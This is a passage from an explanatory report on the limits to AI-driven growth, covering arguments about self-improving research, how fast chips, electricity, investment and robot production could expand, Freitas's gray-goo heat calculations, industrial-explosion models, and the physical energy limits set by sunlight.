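Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes a different objection in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Runaway growth requires that each model can improve the next, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that the loop does not weaken as it repeats. Lambert agrees that AI is becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to break all three assumptions. He argues that the more agents and chips a developer puts to work on a problem, the more of their effort is wasted or repeated. He expects progress over the next few years to be closer to linear than exponential.

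The main friction Lambert describes is that AI systems can automate only narrow research. They are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful, and the best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without harming the model's other abilities. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

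The agents' solution that did not carry over to full-sized models illustrates this friction, as do the rejected test designs at METR. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances by flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that if people only set the direction, each can direct far more work than before.

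Friction is also a weaker argument for a straight line than it may seem, because Jones's equation already allows for duplicated effort, through the exponent λ, and for ideas getting harder to find, through the exponent β. As in Naam's earlier argument, equal gains each year would require research returns of 0.5 or less, which is below every central estimate for AI software. A strict compute bottleneck would come closer to Lambert's picture. If extra labour stopped helping altogether and β were 0.5, ability would grow with the square of time, which is much slower in the long run than any exponential.

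Lambert wrote in March 2026, before most of the measurements described here. If METR is right, progress sped up in the following months instead of staying linear, at least on tests with clear answers. His argument is stronger as a prediction about which parts of research will be automated last. Those parts would determine how fast research could go once AI systems had taken over the rest.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

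Developers could also choose to slow down. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to do so in September 2026 because their systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Anthropic expects its figures for AI's share of research work to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company, which could help the public tell whether a slowdown was real.

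A developer could slow the loop directly by waiting before it used each new model for research on the next one. A two-week wait would lengthen a four-month generation by only about 12%, but it would double the length of a generation that AI systems had cut to two weeks. By Ord's theorem, a fixed wait of any length would rule out singular growth. It would not prevent fast growth, and the developer could still use its existing models to improve the software around them.

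A company that slowed down alone could also be overtaken by the others. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by a single developer would mainly change which one was in front. It said it would probably slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Checking on one another would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

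## Chips, electricity and money: how fast computing power can grow

AI companies that won't slow down for one another are still limited by how quickly they can get chips, buildings and electricity. All three are scarce at present, yet the computing power available for AI keeps growing very fast.

### More chips, better chips and more spending

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of roughly 10,000 times. The computing power of chips sold also grew faster in 2023, about sixfold, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. This growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is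 not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. The rest of the growth must come from spending:

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.68

Spending on chips is therefore rising by about 68% a year, which accounts for a little over half of the doublings. Growth in training can be split the same way, as costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2.

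The money buys more chips as well as better ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises an earlier Epoch AI study, which found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips in them 1.6-fold, so more chips and better chips contributed about equally.

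Some of the growth in training compute cannot last, because it comes from longer training runs. Runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start later, with newer chips and better methods. If run length had stayed constant, training compute would have grown 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

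The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. Epoch AI points out that if a few developers used most of the supply, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the supply did. Suppose the largest training run took 1% of the world's AI computing power this year. If the computing power used for the largest run kept growing fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, that share would double every year and reach 100% in less than seven years.

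### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a new projection in November 2026. According to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, the agency expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives their consumption in 2025 as 485 terawatt-hours. The yearly growth factor is

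(1,000 / 485)^(1/5) ≈ 1.16

At 16% a year, data centres' electricity consumption takes nearly five years to double, compared with nine months for chip sales. This is partly because data centres also do a lot of ordinary computing, which grows slowly. AI-focused data centres increased their consumption by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

Chips also do more computing with each unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. Computing per watt at these sites must therefore be doubling about every 23 months, or growing by 43% a year.

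That figure allows a rough estimate of how much computing the projected electricity could support. In April, the IEA expected AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030. Gains of 43% a year over the same period would multiply computing per watt by about six. Together, these give about 18 times as much AI computing in 2030 as in 2025, or growth of about 1.8-fold a year. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI computing capacity would increase about 120 times. The 18-fold estimate may be somewhat low, because the same method gives growth of only 2.1-fold for 2025. Still, the IEA's projection implies that growth in AI computing will slow markedly unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has been.

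The useful work AI does could grow faster than computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people have taken up new uses, such as video generation and agents, that can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

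Even in 2030, data centres would use only around 3% of the world's electricity, so total supply is less of a problem than delivering a lot of power to one place quickly. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If they ran at that capacity all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, which is most of the increase the IEA expects.

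Before such a site can connect, the grid operator has to check that existing lines and transformers can carry the load, and may have to build more. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that includes renewable power and storage as well as data centres. The agency calculates that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term. A data centre might, for example, get a connection sooner by agreeing to cut its consumption when the grid is under strain.

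Some developers in the United States plan to generate their own power from natural gas. To make the supply reliable, they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need. Gas turbines are also scarce. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's findings, gives their lead time as five years and reports that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of onsite power but are building only 5.6.

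### Memory, packaging and factories

An AI processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Chip-makers stack high-bandwidth memory in layers and place it beside the processor. They then join the parts through thousands of tiny connections, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of either memory or packaging limits the number of finished chips, however many processors the factories can make. The IEA expects the current memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

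New factories take longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. The table compares such lead times with the computing power of chips sold, which grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Input | Lead time | Growth in chip sales over that time |
|---|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | 2.5 to 6 times |
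| Gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | 7 times |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | 6 to 16 times |
| TSMC's Arizona factory | about 3.5 years | 25 times |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | about 100 times |

A long lead time does not prevent fast growth if buyers order early enough, but someone has to commit the money years before knowing how large demand will be. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing, so turbine makers would not have to prepare for a hundredfold increase. Still, if AI-focused data centres kept increasing their electricity consumption by 50% a year, they would use more than seven times as much after five years. A manufacturer that expanded to meet that growth could be left with idle factories if demand collapsed.

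Manufacturers are being cautious. *The IEA Weighs in* expects them to expand existing factories modestly but build few new ones. This caution limits how fast computing power can grow, though the limit would loosen if manufacturers became more confident that demand would last.

### A country short of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its capacity. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove and so how much power the computers could draw, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia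 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre. This percentage implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s. *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million, in which case Horinger would have about 5% of its capacity.

The gap exists because Huawei lacks enough good chips, largely because US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times the H100's performance. Construction was about as fast as at the largest American projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025. China is not short of energy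 either. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of its power supply.

Plentiful electricity can partly make up for inefficient chips. Horinger uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. If Colossus 2 uses roughly a gigawatt, it needs only a third to a half as much power per H100 equivalent. Huawei can pay for the extra power, but power cannot replace memory it cannot buy or make.

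Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, which would cancel much of Huawei's gain. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei's position is evidence that a government can limit how fast another country's computing power grows for years, at least while only a few suppliers make the necessary chipmaking machines.

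### Money

The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, to around $700 billion. Epoch AI calculates that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its share before the boom. If that investment grew by 68% a year, the same rate as spending on chips, while the economy grew by 2%, the share would reach about 10% by early 2030. Long before the share approached 100%, other uses of the same workers, materials and savings would become too valuable to give up.

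Companies can also run short of money much sooner than a whole economy. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep investing at the same pace. The IEA therefore expects the growth of data centres to depend on market sentiment, including investors' expectations of returns on AI.

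The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index that includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and ended the day about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to data centres. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, and the same worries can make lenders demand higher interest.

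In August, Epoch AI had concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. The fall in shares weakens that conclusion but does not refute it. Share prices can fall without chip orders falling, and Sevilla found that demand for AI is growing much faster than supply, which gives companies a reason to keep buying chips.

A cut in spending on chips would also take time to stop the growth in computing power. If spending stayed constant and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the computing power sold each year would still rise by 49%. If spending halved, the computing power sold in the following year would fall by about a quarter. But new chips add to those already running, so the world's total would still grow by about 45% that year, ignoring any chips that owners retired.

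### Landauer's limit and the best possible silicon

Better chips get round shortages of both electricity and money, so it matters how much better they can become. Forethought's estimate of the room for improvement rests on Landauer's limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961 by considering what happens when a computer erases a bit. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it, by setting it to 0 whatever it was before, leaves only one. The laws of thermodynamics do not allow this loss of disorder unless the surroundings gain at least as much disorder in the form of heat. The minimum heat is

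E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit with a microscopic glass bead that could sit in either of two positions in a laser trap. When they forced it into one position, erasing the bit, the average heat approached Landauer's value as they worked more slowly.

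Present chips are very far from Landauer's limit. The world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so these chips could do about 3 × 10¹² operations per joule. At Landauer's limit, the energy they used for one operation could erase more than 100 million bits. If each operation requires ten erasures, as Forethought assumes, energy efficiency could rise about 10 million times. Starting from Forethought's higher figure for the efficiency of chips in 2025, the possible gain is about 3 million times.

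Today's silicon chips will probably not get close to the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Their transistors must switch fast and almost never make an error, which takes far more energy than a slow, idealised erasure. Moving signals along wires also uses energy, and current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the minimum for each of these losses in CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. It concludes that CMOS chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, making them roughly 200 times as efficient as the chips of the time.

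At 43% a year, a 200-fold gain from 2023 would take about 15 years, until the late 2030s. Progress would probably slow before then, as engineers used up the easier improvements. Chip designers have also gained speed by using numbers with fewer bits, but this method has a limit because every number needs at least one bit.

Going further would require a different kind of hardware. At the same pace, the remaining 3-million-fold gain in Forethought's estimate would take about 42 years. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use even less energy. Nobody has built one that could compete with ordinary AI chips, so this does little to raise the limit for the next few years.

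### Earlier bottlenecks

Chip-makers have met limits before and usually found a way round them, though not always quickly. Processors became faster mainly by running more steps per second until the early 2000s, when the heat became unmanageable. Intel abandoned a planned high-speed design in 2004 and began selling chips with two processing cores in 2005. Single-core speed never returned to its old rate of growth, but total computing power kept growing because chips could do more at once. AI training benefited greatly because it splits easily into parallel parts.

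The problem of printing finer circuits took much longer to solve. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet light for this purpose in the 1980s, and chip-makers first used it in mass production around 2019. In the meantime, chip-makers kept shrinking circuits with older kinds of light, partly by printing a single layer in several passes, and this was enough to keep the industry growing.

The packaging shortage is a more recent case. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, expected it to ease in about a year and a half. Nearly three years later, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) still listed advanced packaging as a bottleneck. Yet if the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, it rose about tenfold between early 2024 and mid-2026. A shortage can last for years while supply grows very fast, because demand grows too.

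Getting around one shortage can worsen another. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first Colossus data centre running in 122 days by using mobile gas turbines for power that the local grid could not yet supply. Other developers have since turned to gas. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and companies trying to avoid delays in connecting to the grid may now have to wait for turbines.

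### Slower growth or no growth

The IEA treats most of the present shortages as limits on the speed of growth. It thinks the shortages have made the fastest scenarios for the next few years less likely, but that investment in new equipment and chip production could allow even higher growth in electricity use after 2030. The evidence supports this view for the rest of the decade, because memory, transformers and turbines all have lead times of five years or less, and none of them depends on a material that is about to run out or a method that is about to reach its limits.

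The case for an end to growth is stronger over the longer term, and it does not depend on any single shortage. Several causes of the present growth are temporary. Training runs cannot keep getting longer, a developer cannot use more than all the world's chips, and investment in computing cannot exceed the size of the economy. Once these reach their limits, computing power can grow only through better chips and a larger economy. With chips improving by 43% a year and the economy growing by 3%, it would increase about 1.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every 21 months. Once silicon could not be improved further, growth would fall to the pace of the economy unless engineers had developed a replacement.

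The decline would therefore be gradual, and much could change before it ended. The rough estimate of an 18-fold increase between 2025 and 2030 is already based on electricity consumption growing no faster than the IEA expects. Ten more years of growth at 1.5-fold a year would add another factor of almost 60. Together, these increases would multiply computing power about a thousandfold in 15 years, although Thorstad was right that chips, factories and power supplies cannot all improve thousands of times overnight. Computing power could grow faster than that for long only if the economy that produces the chips and power stations also grew much faster than it does today.

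## Machines that build machines, and the limits set by heat and sunlight

An economy could grow much faster than today's if machines built more machines without human workers. The most extreme version of this idea is "gray goo", a mass of microscopic robots that consume living things to make copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler warned about it in *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book about assembling products molecule by molecule. He thought tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

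### Gray goo and waste heat

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how fast this could happen. The simplest robot that Freitas thought might manage it has about 70 million atoms, including two arms and a small computer, and needs about 100 seconds to build a copy. It weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon that it could build with, so the number of robots could reach

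1.1 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10³² ≈ 2¹⁰⁹

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take three hours. (Freitas gets about two hours, because in his formula the finished parts of a robot start work before the whole robot is complete.)

The robots would run into limits, just as limits keep bacteria from outweighing the Earth in two days. One limit is distance. Robots released from a single place and drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Another limit is materials. The designs of the time used far more sulfur than living things or rocks contain, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a designer might avoid this by using other elements.

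Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots releases about 100 megajoules of heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates is

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, T its absolute temperature, σ a physical constant and ε a number close to 1 that depends on the surface. To radiate more, the Earth has to get hotter. The last doubling releases the most heat, and the table shows how short it could be at various temperatures. Freitas's model leaves out greenhouse gases, so it starts from an average of 8°C.

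| Average temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Robots that warmed the planet by only 4°C would therefore take about 20 months. Faster robots would warm it more and be easier to detect.

Because the heat limit caps the robots' total power, it also caps how many they can build in an hour, so their growth would change from exponential to linear. If the temperature could not exceed 27°C, this would happen when they had consumed 0.001% of the biosphere. Getting that far would take less than three hours, and the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months.

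The 20 months may be an overestimate. Freitas's figures imply about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat in the last doubling, but he calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Robots that got all their energy from the biomass they consumed could not produce more heat than that, and the Earth could radiate that much in about four months at the same temperature. More efficient robots would give even less warning, as the last column of the table shows. Freitas knew of no design that would waste so little energy. Even photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, uses about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon it fixes.

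Robots might instead avoid detection by working slowly. They would then have to outpace regrowth, which Freitas estimates could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere each year. He calculates that ordinary thermometers could detect a sea-floor population of 20,000 tonnes, which would have used less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon. Stopping the robots early would still require someone to take the measurements and have a way to destroy them. Freitas expected defenders to use nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'.

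Drexler later argued that useful manufacturing did not require such robots. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that molecular factories need not be able to move around, feed on natural resources or mutate (abstract quoted in Boing Boing, 2004). A machine that is fixed in place and runs on purified chemicals cannot spread through a forest and consume it. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) added that systems that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, and complained that the scare had diverted attention from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

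This is a good reason not to expect gray goo by accident. Freitas also thought an accident very unlikely, because a robot that could digest every kind of living thing would be so hard to design. Neither argument rules out a deliberate weapon or runaway growth in ordinary industry. A group of factories can make all the parts for more factories even if no machine in them can copy itself.

### Factories that build factories

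*The Industrial Explosion*, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought in 2025, describes a process that would begin with AI systems directing human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and receive constant advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this guidance could double a typical worker's output, that better management could triple a typical firm's output, and that people leaving office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold, which Forethought thinks could take only a few years.

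Robots would then take over manual work, including building robots and factories, and their number might double in about a year. Eventually the machines would shrink to the scale that Drexler imagined, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines could ultimately double theirs in days or weeks.

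They reach the figure of one year in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The published text has billions, which must be a slip.) If everything they made went into more buildings and equipment, they would match the existing stock in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Davidson and Hadshar expect the savings from running factories day and night to outweigh labour costs and construction time. They also expect AI management to make production two to four times faster, which lowers the estimate to a year or less.

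The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the factory already exists. Including the need to build new factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing the human engineers and managers with AI halves it.

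Both results depend on how much AI could improve production, which nobody has measured. Without the gain from AI management, the manufacturing figures give about two years. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say at one point that the first doublings would probably take a few years.

They also expect the growth to accelerate. In other industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled a few times, and a robot that costs half as much to build can be copied twice as fast. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings in the number of robots, N, then

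dN/dt = kN^(1 + 1/n)

This is singular growth for any n. Davidson and Hadshar put n between 1 and 5. If n is 3 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. The equation then reaches infinity after 4.8 years, so something would have to stop the growth before then.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the limit to be energy rather than raw materials. If humanoid robots needed 100 watts each, as a human body does, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ of them, or about two for every three square metres of land. At 50 kg of iron each, they would need 5 trillion tonnes, about 19 times the iron resources listed in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. Ordinary rock contains far more iron, but extracting it takes more energy. Davidson and Hadshar are therefore probably right that materials would not set the final limit, but a shortage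 of good ore could slow growth well before sunlight did.

### What the industrial data show

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another, such as the machinery that steel mills buy and the steel that machinery makers buy. He then applied a method that the mathematician John von Neumann developed in the 1930s to calculate the fastest rate at which such a set of industries can expand together. Assuming that robots did all the work and that all output went into further expansion, Binder found that output would double roughly every year with the production methods of 2017.

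The current economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and building more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. Binder finds that the robots' output would still double every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* also uses the tables to estimate how raw materials would affect growth. It gives the economy a growth rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every 10.6 months. Mining poorer ores would reduce the rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what is left. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years to double.

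These figures apply to an economy already reorganized to build machines, whereas today's has few capable robots and too few of the tools for making them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Existing robot production would also have to grow a great deal. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, an established product, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

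Denain and Rivière then considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, assuming that people still ran the factories. The scarcest parts would be precision gearboxes for the joints, and the current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. That would be a huge increase, but still small compared with the world's billions of manual workers. During those three years, human-run factories and their suppliers would limit how fast production grew.

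### Weak links

Many economists think the slowest tasks would hold growth back for much longer. Charles Jones, whose equation describes how research drives technology, develops this argument with his Stanford colleague Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, which they call weak links. In their model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so even unlimited output from some tasks cannot make up for the lack of another.

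A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5 and that machines suddenly do a share s of the tasks, measured by cost, in unlimited amounts. If the supply of everything else stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If software accounted for 2% of costs, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. Automating half of the economy would double output, automating 90% would raise it tenfold, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

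Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data since 1950 and simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In a more extreme version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite in about 2060. Even then, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

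The results depend on the past being a good guide. Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks machines had taken over in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary. More importantly, a machine that could do any job would be unlike earlier machines, which each did a few. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation is likely to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. The projections are certainly far apart:

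| Projection | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern, 2075 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case, 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
| Bayesian Investor, 2040 | at least 30% | at most 2.6 years |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 52% | 20 months |
| Binder, all output reinvested | about 100% | about 1 year |

The rows differ in what they measure. Jones and Tonetti project the value of everything the economy produces, while Binder projects the physical quantity of goods. If robots made cars almost free, a huge increase in the number of cars would add little to the value of output, and haircuts and childcare would make up more of it. Physical output could therefore double every year while its value grew much more slowly. Binder argues that the physical quantity matters more for military power, because it determines how many weapons a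 country can build.

Binder also argues that output could still grow a lot even if weak links exist. Suppose that every product requires 20 equally laborious tasks and that robots can do all but one. The workers from the other 19 can move to the remaining task, so 20 times as many people can do it and output can rise 20-fold. That increase would take 121 years at 2.5% annual growth, but a little over four years if output doubled every year. Binder expects engineers to automate the last task in the meantime.

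The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that workers are interchangeable. If the remaining task were repairing the machines that print computer chips, most former drivers and shop assistants could not quickly learn to do it. Such weak links could hold back the whole economy for years. They would be less of an obstacle to an industry that made only robots, factories and power stations, because it would not need many of the jobs that are hardest to automate.

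Weak links that limit production may not limit the harm AI can do, because some harms require only tasks it can already perform. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when every link is essential, breaking just one can be very damaging. An AI system that was superhuman only at writing software would add little to economic output, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

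### Institutions and permission

Even if robots could do every task, people would still have to decide to use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on what the AI systems can do. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and call for society to become more resilient instead of relying mainly on making AI systems safe.

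Factory construction times offer some support for their view. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. The physics is the same in both places and the available machinery is much the same, so much of the difference must come from how people organise the work, including permits, suppliers and experienced builders. Institutions would therefore slow the growth more in some countries than in others.

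Binder uses this unevenness to argue that institutions would only delay an industrial explosion. If one US state banned the robots, builders could move to another. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed on a ban, others could go ahead, and any that did would become much richer within a few years.

This argument is strongest once a self-expanding industry exists. Before that, a country would need advanced chips, gearboxes and machine tools, and only a few suppliers make some of these. The export controls that have held back Huawei show that governments can exploit such dependence for years. A delay could also matter more than Binder suggests when he calls a few years a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. If output doubled every year,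 industrial capacity would grow eightfold in three years, and a three-year delay would give governments that much longer to prepare.

### From 20 terawatts to the output of the Sun

No government could lift the limits that physics sets on energy use. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The table shows how many times energy use would have to double to reach three physical landmarks. At 2% growth a year, each doubling takes 35 years.

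| Energy use equals | Doublings from today | At 2% a year | At one doubling a year | At one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6 | 210 years | 6 years | 6 months |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 | 455 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's entire output | 44 | 1,540 years | 44 years | 3.7 years |

After six doublings, the waste heat would be a serious climate problem even if no one burned any fossil fuel. In the radiation formula Freitas used, temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so an extra 1% of power raises it by about 0.25%, or 0.7°C. The real warming would probably be more than twice as large, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. After 13 doublings, the average surface temperature would be above 80°C by the same formula.

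Solar panels on the ground would partly avoid this, since much of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. They are limited by the amount of land. According to *Part 4* of Binder's series, panels covering all of it could supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today. At around 100 terawatts, the panel design would need more iodine and caesium than the world's current reserves, though other sources or materials might replace them. Copper would start to run short only when panels covered most of the land.

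Sunlight also sets a rate limit. A solar panel has to produce as much energy as it took to make before it can pay for a replacement, so no economy that depends on such panels can grow faster than

1 / payback time

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so an energy supply built from them could double every eight months or so at best. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* describes a much thinner panel that would last only one year. A system of these panels, including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, would generate the energy used to build it in about 10 days. Once the calculation includes the factories and the time needed to build them, the energy supply could double every 16 days. Nobody makes such panels on a large scale, and robots or chips might take longer to produce. The result shows only that energy would not prevent growth far faster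 than one doubling a year.

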